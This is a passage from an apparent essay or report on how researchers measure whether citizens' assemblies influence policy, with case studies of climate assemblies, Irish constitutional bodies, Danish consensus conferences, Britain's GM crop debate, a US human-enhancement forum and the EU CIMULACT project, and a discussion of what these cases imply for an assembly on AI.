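A scenario workshop can reach decision-makers more directly than the table suggests. In the project behind the Danish Board of Technology's *The Future Energy System in Denmark*, energy companies and researchers wanted a dialogue with members of parliament, and the Board made involving the politicians its main aim. Officials who spend two days helping to build four scenarios don't need a report to understand them. The risk is that citizens speak less, or less freely, when decision-makers are in the room.

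Assemblies produce recommendations, while scenario workshops and design fiction widen the range of options, so it makes sense to use them together. An assembly on AI that starts with expert briefings will mostly choose among the experts' options. If its members first handle artefacts from several imagined futures and choose the dimensions along which a set of scenarios will differ, they can ask the experts about possibilities that the briefing left out. They can then vote on which future they prefer, work backwards from it to decisions the authority faces now, and test their draft recommendations against the futures they would rather avoid. DemocracyNext already lists collectively imagining alternative futures among the activities an assembly can include.

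Artefacts can also help just before the final vote. A designer could turn each draft recommendation into a letter or form that someone would receive if it became policy. Members who supported "human oversight" might find that they had meant quite different things by it while there was still time to fix the wording.

Two extra days for this work would lengthen a four-day assembly by half. To keep the assembly at four days, the organisers could hold a separate workshop beforehand with some of the 300 volunteers who did not get a seat. But in the invented lottery, too few wary non-graduates would be left. A workshop of 24 needs about ten of them to match the population's mixture of education and opinion, and the assembly has already taken 42 of the 48 who volunteered, leaving six. The organisers would therefore have to plan both events before posting the first letter, and send more than 10,000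 letters. They would also have to show the assembly everything the workshop produced, because an official who chose which worlds to pass on would have as much influence over the options as the expert who used to write them.

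## Studies that trace what became of citizens' recommendations

Officials have some influence over what an assembly hears, and much more over what happens to its report. They can adopt a recommendation, weaken it, announce that they were already doing it, or ignore it. To find out whether the assembly changed anything, a researcher has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, but records exist only for what happened.

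### Three meanings of consequence

People who argue about whether assemblies "work" often have different effects in mind. Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, reviewed 131 publications on mini-publics and policy and found that they used "consequence" in three senses. Congruence with decisions is a match between a recommendation and a later policy. Consideration means that politicians, officials or the press took the mini-public's work into account, whatever the final decision. Structural change is a lasting change to policymaking in a field, as when a health ministry starts to convene a panel before every major decision.

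Most of the publications covered more than one of these, but only 16 covered structural change, compared with 105 for congruence and 128 for consideration. This may be because there was little structural change to study, as Carnegie UK reports that most mini-publics are still one-off exercises.

An assembly can have one kind of effect without the others. A citizens' panel on energy and climate in Alberta attracted almost no press coverage, but the local council and its staff considered its recommendations carefully. In Britain, Betts and Wollaston (2018), in *How a Citizens' Assembly helped select committees find social care consensus*, credit an assembly with helping the two parliamentary committees they chaired agree on a unanimous report. That is a real effect on the committees, although Betts and Wollaston had commissioned the assembly themselves, and a unanimous report does not by itself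 change social care.

Congruence is the easiest of the three to measure if the recommendations are precise enough to compare with a policy, but it is also the easiest to misread. After a Canadian deliberative poll, in which a sample of citizens discuss an issue and answer a survey, energy policy came to reflect what the participants wanted. But Jacquet and Van der Does cite a close study of the case, which found that the policy resulted from bargaining among politicians and interest groups and that the poll had very little influence on it.

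### The counterfactual test

Under the counterfactual test, an assembly had no influence on a decision if the authority would have taken the same decision, at the same time and in the same form, without the assembly. This holds even if the text of the decision closely matches the assembly's recommendations.

Suppose a citizens' assembly on AI makes 20 recommendations, and three years later 12 of them match government policy. The government had already planned seven of the 12 before the assembly met. Another two became policy because a court ruling required them.

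| What happened | Recommendations | Match with policy | Influence of the assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government had already planned it | 7 | Yes | No |
| A court ruling required it | 2 | Yes | No |
| The government acted because of the assembly | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| No matching policy followed | 8 | No | No |
| Total | 20 | 12 (60%) | 3 (15%) |

The government can truthfully announce that it has adopted 60% of the recommendations, although the assembly's counterfactual influence was only 15%.

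Real cases don't always fit the table's categories, so a count of matches can miss influence as well as exaggerate it. One of the seven planned measures might be a public register of the AI systems that government offices use, which had been stalled in a ministry for years. If the assembly's report led the ministry to introduce it sooner, that should count as influence. One of the eight failures might be a proposed ban on software that reads pupils' emotions. If the education ministry responded with a permit scheme that it would not otherwise have introduced, that should count too, even though the scheme doesn't match the recommendation. With these two corrections, the number of recommendations that had influence rises to five out of 20, or 25%.

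Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without an assembly, so they have to infer it. The most thorough attempt so far is *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026), a German doctoral dissertation. Its central study, written with eight colleagues, covers 488 recommendations from six climate assemblies. The team compared 410 documents from before and after the assemblies and gathered answers from 76 experts, including officials who had drafted the policies. For each recommendation, two coders then judged how probable the evidence would be if the recommendation had mattered, and how probable it would be if it had not.

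This is Bayes' rule, which fits in one line:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the recommendation mattered ÷ probability if it did not)

Suppose a researcher starts with a 20% chance that a recommendation changed a policy, or odds of 1 to 4. The ministry then publishes a statement thanking the assembly for the idea. Because ministries like to look responsive, the probability of such a statement might be 95% if the recommendation mattered and 80% if it did not. The statement multiplies the odds by about 1.2, which raises the chance only to 23%. Next, an official from a department that had fought the policy says his side would have won if there had been no assembly. If this testimony is six times as likely when the recommendation mattered as when it did not, and is independent of the ministry's statement, the chance rises to 64%.

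Pfeffer's coders made these comparisons by judgement, without assigning numbers, and marked a case as highly uncertain when neither explanation was clearly better supported. They treated a government's own claim to have followed a recommendation as extremely weak evidence. Berlin's government, for example, said it had taken up 43 of its assembly's 47 recommendations in full or in part, but the researchers found that only two had made a difference.

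### Following a recommendation on its way

In *Mini-publics and policy impact analysis*, Poole and Elstub (2025) recommend tracing each proposal from the assembly's report through the institutions that handle it, a process they call filtration. Simply judging whether the assembly had influence reveals little about where a proposal was lost. They look at whether officials accepted, rejected or did not respond to each proposal, or "reconceptualised" it, which means they accepted it but changed its meaning. They tried the method on the social care assembly that Betts and Wollaston's committees commissioned, using official papers and reports to establish what was dropped, at which stage, by whom and why.

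The method starts by classifying the recommendations. *Assessing the substantive outputs of deliberative minipublics* (2025), which builds on Poole and Elstub's scheme, reports that they record whom each recommendation is addressed to, what kind of action it involves, how easy it is to tell whether it has been met, and how large a policy change it would require.

Suppose an assembly recommends that a doctor review every decision by an AI system to refuse a patient treatment. A parliamentary committee endorses reviews only on request, because it is concerned about doctors' time. The health ministry accepts the committee's version and issues guidance that encourages hospitals to offer reviews. A researcher who compares the first text with the last might record a partial match. Tracing each stage also shows that the committee removed the automatic review, that the ministry removed the obligation,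 and that only the committee gave a reason.

Documents may not record the conversation that led officials to drop a proposal. Interviews can fill that gap, but officials forget, and people who ran an assembly may overstate its influence because they want it to have mattered. Pfeffer's team used both documents and interviews, though only 76 of the more than 450 people it approached took part.

### France, counted several ways

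Researchers have traced the recommendations of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate more than those of any other assembly. President Emmanuel Macron convened it after the yellow vest protests, which began over a fuel tax. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot worked out how France could cut its emissions by 40% by 2030. Macron promised to pass their proposals on "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation.

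Estimates of how many of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate's proposals succeeded range from nearly all to about a tenth. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2021), who observed the debates, report in *Deliberating on Climate Action* that Macron committed himself to following up 146 of the 149 measures. In *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) found that, over the longer term, the government implemented 20% of the recommendations and another 51% in a modified form. The activists Bourdeaud and Ollivier, in *What to learn from three French Citizens’ Assemblies?*, counted only 15 measures as implemented. Pfeffer's team compared decisions with what would have happened without the recommendations, and found that 48 recommendations, or 33%, had changed a decision.

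These figures conflict less than they appear to, because governments can make a promise more easily than they can pass a law, and much depends on whether a diluted measure counts. For example, the convention wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The government set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected only a few routes. The proposal failed by a strict count, but by a generous one the government implemented it in modified form. Even the weakened ban may count as influence under the counterfactual test.

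If 71% of the recommendations became policy in some form but only 33% changed a decision, then more than half of those that became policy either would have done so anyway or have too little evidence to tell. This comparison is rough because the two studies covered different periods and defined their categories differently, but it suggests that a third is a better estimate of the convention's influence than either 71% or 10%.

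A third is still a lot for an advisory body. The clearest case is the resulting law on building over farmland and countryside, which commits France to halving the rate within ten years and reaching no net loss by 2050. Officials told Pfeffer's team that the environment ministry had long been losing to mayors and businesses on this issue, and that the convention helped it win. Averchenkova and colleagues add that several recommendations were not part of the established political debate before the convention took them up, which is some evidence that the citizens put new ideas on the agenda.

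They also found that the government preferred recommendations that offered people incentives rather than imposed rules, and that it responded better to detailed recommendations.

The other five assemblies that Pfeffer's team examined did far worse.

| Assembly | Who initiated or commissioned it | Recommendations that changed a decision |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2019–20 | The government | 48 (33%) |
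| United Kingdom, 2020 | Parliament | 0 |
| Scotland, 2020–21 | Parliament and the government | 0 |
| Germany, 2021 | Civil society groups | 0 |
| Austria, 2022 | Citizens and the government | 1 (1%) |
| Berlin, 2022 | Citizens and the city government | 2 (4%) |

Across all six, 51 of the 488 recommendations (about 10%) passed the counterfactual test. The evidence was unclear for another 62. If all 62 had made a difference, the share would be 23%.

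Some 67% of the recommendations went further than existing policy, and only one fell short of it. The authorities ignored or rejected about six in ten of the recommendations that had no effect. The others added little to what the authorities were already doing or planning.

Pfeffer attributes the French result to political leadership. Macron had tied his reputation to the convention and told his government to draft a law from its proposals, whereas officials in Berlin treated their citizens' recommendations as additions to a plan they were already revising. Newspapers, campaigners and opposition parties then attacked the French government each time it weakened a proposal, which made doing so politically riskier. That pressure also made the most influential of the six assemblies the one that the public most readily called a failure. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the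 French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, had called the convention a case of a state making a promise it could not keep, though he wrote before the law had passed.

The explanation is plausible but rests on one success. France differed from the other cases in having a president's promise, recent violent protests, and lawyers who helped the members write their proposals in usable form. Six cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences. However, Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics*, which draws on a review of 121 articles and on cases in Belgium, Ireland and Sweden. They stress strong links with politicians and commitment from them.

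### Scotland, where nothing demonstrably changed

Scotland's Climate Assembly is a useful test of whether a well-run process is enough to influence decisions. Its 106 members met online over seven weekends and produced 81 recommendations. The Scottish Government was legally required to respond, and did so in 162 pages.

In a master's thesis, *Can climate assemblies lead to more ambitious climate policy?*, Einhauser (2025) traced each of the 81 recommendations. Of these, 64 were more ambitious than existing policy, by a generous standard that required only one new climate measure in a recommendation. None of the 81 demonstrably changed a decision. Einhauser concluded that 62 had no effect and that the evidence on the other 19 did not allow a verdict. Of the 62, the government had failed to take up 30, would have made the same decision anyway on 10, and had partly ignored and was partly already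 carrying out the remaining 22.

A proposal for libraries that lend out tools shows how hard it can be to tell whether an assembly influenced policy. After the assembly, the government set a goal of more than 100 such libraries by 2025 and presented this as a response to the assembly. But a charity had been working on a similar proposal in late 2020, and a Green Party representative recalled that the idea was already on its way into a bill. Einhauser did not decide whether the assembly had influenced the goal.

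The thesis should not count as independent confirmation of the zero for Scotland in Pfeffer's table, because Einhauser was a member of the same project. Its interview evidence is also thin, since only six people agreed to interviews after 53 requests, and most of them had helped to run, advise or observe the assembly. None of the officials who wrote the policies in question was interviewed, and they might have said that a recommendation was decisive or that nobody had read it.

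The method can also miss influence that does not come through any single recommendation. The Green representative believed that the assembly had strengthened the party's position in negotiating its 2021 power-sharing agreement with the governing Scottish National Party, because the Greens could point out that ordinary citizens wanted the same things. This is the recollection of one person with a stake in the matter, but if it is right, the assembly affected who governed Scotland and on what terms, even though it scored zero out of 81.

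Einhauser's interviewees gave several explanations for the poor result. Parliament had required the assembly after a Green amendment, so the officials who had to respond to it had not requested it. Assembly members knew too little about existing policy, so they recommended things the government was already doing. 36 of the 81 recommendations, or 44%, lay wholly or partly outside the Scottish Government's powers. Some interviewees thought ministers used these limits on their powers as an excuse, since they could have pressed the UK government to act.

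### Ireland beyond the two famous referendums

Ireland is known in this field for its referendums on same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion in 2018, both of which followed citizens' recommendations. But the two bodies that made those recommendations, the Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 and the Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18, dealt with 15 topics in total. In July 2018, David Farrell, who led the research on both bodies, published a table on the blog politicalreform.ie showing what became of each topic.

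The rest of the record is mixed. The government rejected the Convention's recommendations on economic, social and cultural rights, and Farrell found no progress on its proposals to bring more women into politics. Of ten recommendations on the electoral system, ministers rejected five and passed four to an electoral commission that did not yet exist. The government held a referendum on lowering the minimum age for presidents, but voters rejected the change. The Citizens' Assembly sent parliament 15 main recommendations on the ageing population in December 2017 and had received no reaction seven months later, but parliament did set up a special committee to consider the Assembly's climate report.

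Some of the promised referendums came later. In October 2018 Irish voters removed the offence of blasphemy from the constitution, as the Convention had proposed. In March 2024 they rejected the government's proposed replacement for a clause about women's duties in the home, which the Convention had also discussed.

Farrell concedes that there has "undoubtedly been some cherry-picking", meaning that governments adopted the recommendations that suited them and left the rest. But his tables record congruence, the match between recommendations and later decisions, which is particularly hard to interpret in Ireland. For example, parliament adopted most of the Convention's 12 recommendations on its own procedures in June 2016, although the government had never formally responded to them. An election that February had left no party near a majority, which gave the opposition its own reasons to want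 a stronger parliament.

A reader's comment under Farrell's tables makes the sceptical case well, arguing that the assemblies merely gave cover for referendums that junior coalition partners had demanded and that would have split the larger party if the government had proposed them alone. But this argument may imply that the assemblies did matter. If ministers would not have called a vote without cover, and an assembly supplied it, then the assembly was one of the causes of the vote. To show otherwise, the sceptic must argue that ministers would have found other cover or called the vote anyway at about the same time. That is easy to believe for same-sex marriage, and Farrell's tables cannot rule it out.

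### Which proposals survive

Six national and regional assemblies are too few for statistical analysis, but research on Spanish towns covers more cases. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) try to explain why some citizens' proposals become policy and others do not. Their project followed 611 proposals from 39 participatory processes in 25 municipalities, and Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith describe its methods in a separate article.

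Features of the proposal itself best predicted whether it survived. Proposals were more likely to survive if they were cheap, left the administration's existing practices unchanged, had outside funding and had the support of local officials. The number of proposals a process produced made no difference, which counts against the view of one of Einhauser's interviewees that Scotland's assembly had made too many.

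The Spanish researchers tracked what happened to proposals but did not estimate how many would have become policy without the participants, so their results explain uptake but not influence. They also pooled several forms of participation. *The effects of economic crises on participatory democracy* (Alarcón, Galais and colleagues, 2018), a related analysis, used proposals from 2007–2011. Town halls were running out of money in those years, so cost probably affected uptake more than usual.

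Even so, the climate assemblies fit the Spanish pattern fairly well. France differs from the rest in official support, which often depended there on which ministry wanted a measure. One official recalled that the convention let the environment ministry win arguments it would otherwise have lost to the economy ministry. The French preference for incentives over rules seems to reflect a reluctance to challenge existing practice or the people who benefit from it.

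Two cases suggest that detailed recommendations are more likely to be acted on. France favoured its more detailed recommendations, and Scotland's vague ones made it hard to hold ministers to anything. Without these two cases, I would trust detail less than any other predictor. It is unclear whether detail itself leads to action. A precise text saves officials work and makes evasion obvious, but members may also find it easier to be precise about measures that already have a legal model, and those are likely to be less radical.

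### Why proposals that challenge power tend to fail

When a recommendation would seriously harm a powerful group's interests, that group has reason to fight it at every stage. The people who would benefit are usually more numerous, less organised and less aware of what is happening, and by then the assembly has disbanded. One French official told Pfeffer's team that a proposal's fate depended on how fierce its opponents were, and that the government gave way, partly or completely, when the resistance was "sufficiently violent and strong".

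The more stages a proposal must pass, the more determined opposition reduces its chance of survival. Suppose there are five: the responsible ministry, a rival ministry, consultation with industry, the cabinet and parliament. If a modest proposal has a 90% chance at each stage, and the chances are independent, it has a 59% chance of passing them all. If determined opponents cut the chance at each stage to 60%, the overall chance falls to 8%. Opponents need only block a proposal at one stage, or obtain a small concession at each until they no longer object to it.

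Radical proposals may also fail because they are bad. Pfeffer's interviewees mentioned conflicts with the constitution or with European law, and costs that the members had not considered. Some thought that the French convention had heard too little from business. Such objections are sometimes sincere and sometimes a pretext for protecting an interest, and researchers cannot tell which if they record only whether a proposal survived. Poole and Elstub's method can help, because it involves checking whether officials gave a reason for dropping a proposal and whether they accepted others with the same defect.

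Because of cherry-picking, an assembly's success rate can be a misleading measure of its effect. Berlin's 43 out of 47 would be an excellent result on that measure, but the recommendations that are easiest to adopt are those closest to existing plans, which are also the least likely to change anything. A commissioning body can raise its score by asking a narrow question, steering members towards modest requests and then granting most of them.

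The obstacles can be overcome, as the French law on farmland shows. Pfeffer's team found that recommendations broke a political deadlock in seven of the 51 cases in which they changed a decision. Far more often, they added substance to an existing plan (29 cases) or helped it advance (also 29). Eight recommendations introduced an idea that policymakers had not seriously considered. No recommendation reversed a government's position or stopped a policy that a government had planned.

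Researchers' sympathies could bias this evidence. In *The Impacts of Democratic Innovations*, Jacquet, Ryan and van der Does (2023) warn that the field has focused on successes, partly because many of its scholars also campaign for the methods they study. Pfeffer thanks friends at an association promoting climate assemblies in the acknowledgements, so the study's largely negative results are more credible than similar results from an opponent would be.

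### From climate and constitutions to technology

The percentages in these studies should not be applied to AI. Climate assemblies took place in countries that already had emissions targets and many plans for meeting them, which explains why so many recommendations added nothing new and why the most common form of influence was to strengthen an existing plan. Few governments have targets or plans as settled as these for advanced AI. An assembly on AI might therefore find more room for new ideas, but fewer half-finished measures that its support could help get adopted.

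Irish constitutional reform is a poor model for another reason. The government could put a single question to voters on a fixed day, the result was binding, and no industry stood to lose billions. Some questions about AI are similar, such as whether the police may use face recognition in public places. But a rule on how developers train their most capable models would be technical, need constant revision, and affect some of the richest companies in the world.

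Most countries would have more trouble than Scotland did with recommendations that require powers their governments lack, because the leading AI developers are American and Chinese. An assembly in Lisbon or Nairobi could recommend conditions on the training of new models, but its government could not impose them even if it agreed. The assembly would have more success with rules for the use of AI in the country's own schools, hospitals and courts.

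Cost and entrenched interests seem likely to obstruct recommendations on AI too, since neither is peculiar to climate policy. Assemblies on AI also seem likely to need a powerful sponsor. It is less clear whether an assembly could stop something from going ahead. The climate assemblies mostly asked governments to do more, so the fact that none of them got a plan cancelled is weak evidence about an assembly that asks for a halt. Panels on earlier technologies are a closer comparison, because they sometimes had to consider directly whether something should be halted.

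Attribution will be harder too. Pfeffer's team could compare each recommendation with years of published climate policy and then follow it for one to three years. AI policy can change completely in that time for reasons unrelated to citizens' recommendations. If a government had adopted a licensing rule in the autumn of 2026, the break-ins by AI models that summer would have been an obvious alternative explanation. A commissioning body could make attribution much easier by publishing, before the first meeting, a dated list of the AI measures it already intends to take. Anyone could then exclude those measures from the recommendations it later claims to have adopted.

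## Case histories from earlier technologies

Citizens have advised on several emerging technologies while governments could still refuse or redirect them. Four of these exercises are documented well enough to trace: the Danish consensus conferences that began in 1987, Britain's 2003 debate on genetically modified (GM) crops, a 2008 American forum on human enhancement, and a European project that turned citizens' hopes for the future into research topics from 2015 to 2018.

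### Denmark's consensus conferences

The Danish parliament set up the Board of Technology in 1986, at first for a limited period, to inform public debate and advise politicians. A year later the Board ran its first consensus conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. The sociologists Marris and Joly think the subject suited the method because advances in genetics were raising ethical and social questions as well as technical ones.

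A consensus conference is much smaller than a citizens' assembly. *The Danish consensus conference* evaluates a model in which 12 to 16 lay people prepare over two weekends and then question experts and interested parties in public. They write a joint document, agreeing on its content through discussion rather than by majority vote. A conference can show what a mixed group concludes after hearing the evidence, and why, but the group is too small to show what proportion of Danes hold a view.

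The method owes much of its reputation to two decisions by the Danish parliament, which writers on technology assessment often credit to the panels. After the 1987 conference, parliament decided not to fund gene technology in animals under a research programme. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, it adopted a policy against irradiating any food except dry spices, and Denmark kept to that policy.

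This is evidence of congruence, and it comes largely from people close to the Board. Other factors could also explain it. A minority government ran Denmark for most of the 1980s, and opposition parties repeatedly combined to pass environmental policies that it did not want. Parliament had removed nuclear power from the country's energy plans in 1985 and passed a law on gene technology in 1986, before any panel met, so its members may already have been cautious. Other countries reached a similar position on irradiation without a Danish panel. In 1999 the European Union agreed a list of foods that companies may irradiate and sell in every member state, and it contained only dried herbs, spices and vegetable seasonings.

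The case that the conference influenced policy is stronger for the 1987 decision. Parliament had created the Board to advise it, and the research programme was under discussion at the time. A general mood of caution also does not fully explain why politicians would exclude one branch of research from a programme they otherwise supported. A researcher would need drafts of the programme from before the conference, and testimony from the politicians who changed them, to settle the question.

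For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed members of parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and polled the public on whether they knew about the conferences. He concluded that participation should be understood as a facilitating mechanism, a more modest role than determining what parliament does. *Listened to, but not heard!* (2018) reports that debates on GM food in the Danish parliament ignored core public concerns, above all the feeling that such food is unnatural. That feeling is harder for politicians to turn into law than advice about a budget line is to act on.

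The Board became a permanent public institution in 1995. By 2011 it had organised more than 20 consensus conferences, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of participatory processes. That autumn, word spread that the 2012 budget might close it. EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, protested in an open letter to the president of parliament that Denmark would cut itself off from a field in which it led (EPTA, 2011). The protest failed, and in June 2012 the Board became a private foundation that relies on commissioned projects for its income.

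EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* gives the Board's account of the background. Members of parliament generally valued its work, but Danish politics had split into two blocs that talked to each other less, and demand for independent assessments fell. Requests for parliamentary hearings had dropped sharply over the previous five years. Horst's *On the weakness of strong ties* (2014) suggests that the Board's success in becoming an established institution may partly explain why the public did not defend it. The Board had built close ties to politicians, and had no popular following to support it when they lost interest.

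### GM Nation?

The British government sponsored a much larger exercise before deciding whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. The official aim was to give ministers meaningful information about the range of public views, particularly at the grass roots (Gaskell 2004, *Science policy and society*). The government promised to take lay perspectives into account along with its experts' advice (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*), but this did not require it to follow the public's advice.

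The main events took place in the summer of 2003, when anyone could come to a public meeting or fill in a feedback form, on paper or online. GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, an article on a campaign site, gives the results from the official report. On 54% of the 36,557 forms, people said that GM crops should never be grown in the UK. On another 18%, they said they would accept the crops only if there was no risk of cross-contamination, and on just 2%, they found them acceptable in any circumstances.

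Those people had chosen to take part, and a large number of volunteers does not correct for that. If opponents are five times as likely as supporters to fill in a form, about 83% of the forms from an evenly divided public will come from opponents, whether 400 people reply or 40,000.

The organisers had foreseen the problem and set up ten "narrow but deep" discussion groups, which excluded people with significant prior knowledge of the controversy or involvement in it. According to Open University teaching material, each group met twice, at the beginning and end of the consultation. The organisers reported that these people started out less hostile than the volunteers and became more worried as they learned more. That would suggest that information, as well as self-selection, produced some of the opposition. But ten small groups are too few to measure national opinion, and this interpretation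 of the discussions is the organisers' own.

A survey described in Ipsos' *GM Food* gave a better check. Interviewers spoke face to face with a nationally representative quota sample of 1,363 people between 19 July and 12 September 2003, just after the debate had formally closed. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*, compared the survey answers with the forms and found that the forms did not fully represent the public. The survey found outright opposition, but also a good deal of ambivalence. The official evaluators, whose team included some of the same researchers, had 12 months of behind-the-scenes access. They concluded that the debate had overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

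Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, announced the government's decision on 9 March 2004. She said there was no scientific case for a blanket ban on GM crops. She approved one herbicide-tolerant maize in principle, subject to conditions, and opposed growing GM beet and oilseed rape the way farmers had grown them in official trials. In those trials, the GM beet and oilseed rape had been worse for farmland wildlife than the conventional crops, and the GM maize had been better. The results came out in October 2003, too late for anyone in the debate to discuss them.

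The government decided crop by crop, following the trial results. Most people who filled in the forms had rejected GM crops in general, so a government that acted on their answers would have refused the maize too. The debate may have had more effect on the conditions. Contamination was one of the main worries on the forms, and Beckett promised to consult on keeping GM and other crops apart and on making the GM industry compensate farmers who lost money because of it. However, organic farmers and environmental groups had demanded the same protections for years.

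Three weeks later Bayer, the maize's developer, abandoned it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. No British farmer ever grew it commercially. Comparing only the forms with what farmers grew would suggest that the public got everything it asked for, even though the government had decided against what most of the forms requested. British shoppers probably had more influence than the people who filled in the forms. Supermarkets had begun removing GM ingredients from their own brands in the late 1990s, so a farmer who grew the maize could not count on finding a buyer.

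### The American forum on human enhancement

In March 2008, researchers at two American universities asked panels about products that mostly did not exist, such as implants and drugs that might improve healthy people's memory, sight or strength. The British debate, by contrast, had concerned crops that companies were ready to sell. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), who organised the American exercise, report on it in *National Citizens’ Technology Forum*. They adapted the Danish method to a large country by running panels at six sites and linking them online.

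The 74 participants answered newspaper and internet advertisements and received $500 each. A brochure quoted in the Foresight Institute's *US citizens weigh in on nanotechnology for human enhancement* gives the number as 86, without explaining the difference. Republicans made up 9% of the panels but 27% of the population, and 31% of panellists had been to graduate school, compared with 9% nationally. The panels read a 61-page briefing, met for a weekend, questioned experts in nine two-hour online sessions, and met for a second weekend to write a report at each site.

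The briefing included six fictional scenes, most of them written like product announcements. Scientists in the field had checked that the scenes were technically plausible. In one, a company offers a brain chip that streams information into its owner's head overnight. The chip gradually makes natural sleep impossible, so the owner has to wear a magnetic cage around the head at night, and the company promises "the best nights sleep ever". In another, prisoners work without bars or restraints because they carry injected drugs that radio signals can release. Crossing the first boundary causes nausea, the second unconsciousness, and the third death.

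Before the discussions, the panellists on average supported bionic eyes, were neutral about implants for communicating with people or computers, and opposed the drugs for prisoners. Afterwards they opposed every enhancement they were asked about except implants that detect disease early. Average support for government research spending on enhancement fell from 7.3 to 6.3 on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. Yet 98% called themselves hopeful about the technologies both before and after. Many panellists seem to have wanted the research to continue while disliking most of the products it might lead to.

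The scenes may have caused part of this shift. A chip that ruins its owner's sleep is harder to support than one described only by its benefits, and the researchers chose which drawbacks to include. They had no comparison group that discussed the subject without reading the scenes, so nobody can separate the effect of the scenes from that of the experts or the discussion. Using scenes was still reasonable, because people need something concrete to think about when a technology does not exist yet, even though whoever supplies it will affect their answers. Before the forum, 55% of the panellists had no opinion on whether the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 3% afterwards.

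All six reports recommended effective regulation and better public information. Five recommended funding treatments for disease ahead of enhancements for healthy people, and five recommended fair access for those who needed the technologies most. Hamlett and colleagues urged decision-makers to pay careful attention, but no decision-maker had agreed to respond. *The U.S. National Citizens’ Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a later book chapter, confirms that the recommendations had no formal or direct link to policy, but does not rule out indirect effects.

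Guston (2008), in *Arizona Institute for Nanoelectronics*, lists public input among the requirements of the 2003 act that authorised much of America's nanotechnology research, but such a requirement does not oblige anyone to use the input. North Carolina State University's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns* describes the forum's purpose as developing a format for informed discussion while policies are still forming, and the forum did well by that standard. The panellists left feeling more competent to discuss such subjects but less confident that their opinions could affect politics. Their loss of confidence was reasonable, since nobody had promised to use their reports.

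### CIMULACT and the European research programme

The European Commission paid for a more ambitious attempt to connect citizens' views of the future to spending. CIMULACT, short for "Citizen and Multi-Actor Consultation on Horizon 2020", was meant to supply topics for the last three years of the EU's research programme. CIMULACT estimated the funding for those years at €30 billion. The Danish Board of Technology, by then a foundation, coordinated the project.

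*Report on the impact of the project* (Hebáková, Ratinger and colleagues, 2018) documents how the partners turned visions into topics. It is a frank but internal evaluation, written by people who worked for one of the partner organisations.

| Stage | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National workshops, November 2015 to January 2016 | 1,088 citizens in 30 countries | 179 visions of a desirable future |
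| Clustering workshop, February 2016 | 26 project partners and 11 outside experts | 26 social needs, merged into 12 |
| Milan workshop, April 2016 | About 100 citizens, experts and partners | 48 research scenarios |
| Consultations, August to October 2016 | 977 people in workshops and 3,458 online, including experts and officials | Ratings, comments and additions |
| Partners' meeting, November 2016 | Core partners | 48 draft topics |
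| Brussels conference, December 2016 | 46 partners, 11 experts, 2 advisers and 16 Commission officials | 23 research topics |

Citizens wrote the visions, but Hebáková and colleagues list no citizens among the people who sorted the visions into needs or at the two meetings that produced the final topics. Some themes were missing from those topics. For example, at least 9% of the visions touched on security and freedom, but none of the 23 topics dealt explicitly with these themes.

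The Commission's work programme, published in October 2017, changed more. Hebáková and colleagues searched it for keywords from the citizens' topics and compared the contexts. They found that 15 of the 23 topics (65%) overlapped with something in the programme, though the wording could differ. For example, the topic "I am empowered to lead my changes" corresponds to a call named "Research for inclusive growth: addressing the socioeconomic effects of technological transformations".

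Changes in wording matter less than changes in intent. Three independent experts compared four pairs of citizens' and Commission topics that the evaluators had chosen as good examples of overlap. They put the similarity at 91% for liveable cities, 81% for people and technology, 58% for transport and 48% for personalised medicine. The citizens' topic on personalised medicine placed it within a holistic approach to health, while the Commission's emphasised the science and technology. On transport, the citizens cared most about links between towns and the surrounding countryside, while the Commission cared most about Europe as a whole. A citizens' topic on energy aimed to give people power over smart energy systems, so that suppliers would not use them as a new way to raise profits. The evaluators found this aim only "implicitly" in the corresponding calls.

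The eight topics without a match included "Debating alternative economic models" and "Balanced work-life model". Both would have challenged existing arrangements more than research on healthier food does, so their lack of a match fits the cherry-picking that researchers found in Spanish towns. But several of the other six were about education and learning, and would have challenged little.

The 65% overlap again shows only congruence between the citizens' topics and the programme. The topics were broad, the programme was very large, and most officials already wanted better health care and more liveable cities. The project's own comparison found that 10 of 16 expert foresight studies mentioned at least one of its topics, so many of the ideas were already in circulation. Hebáková and colleagues acknowledge that overlap cannot show what the citizens contributed, so they asked the officials who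 wrote the programme.

The project sent a survey to 215 officials and received 23 complete answers. Seven of the 23 had followed the project closely. Three of the 23 had used its results, and one of these said that a topic in the programme came from merging three of the citizens' topics. The other 20 had not used the results. Two officials said the results arrived too late, and another said the ideas were already in the draft. The evaluators separately interviewed five officials, four of whom had used the results in some way, but three of the five had attended the project's final conference, so they were hardly typical.

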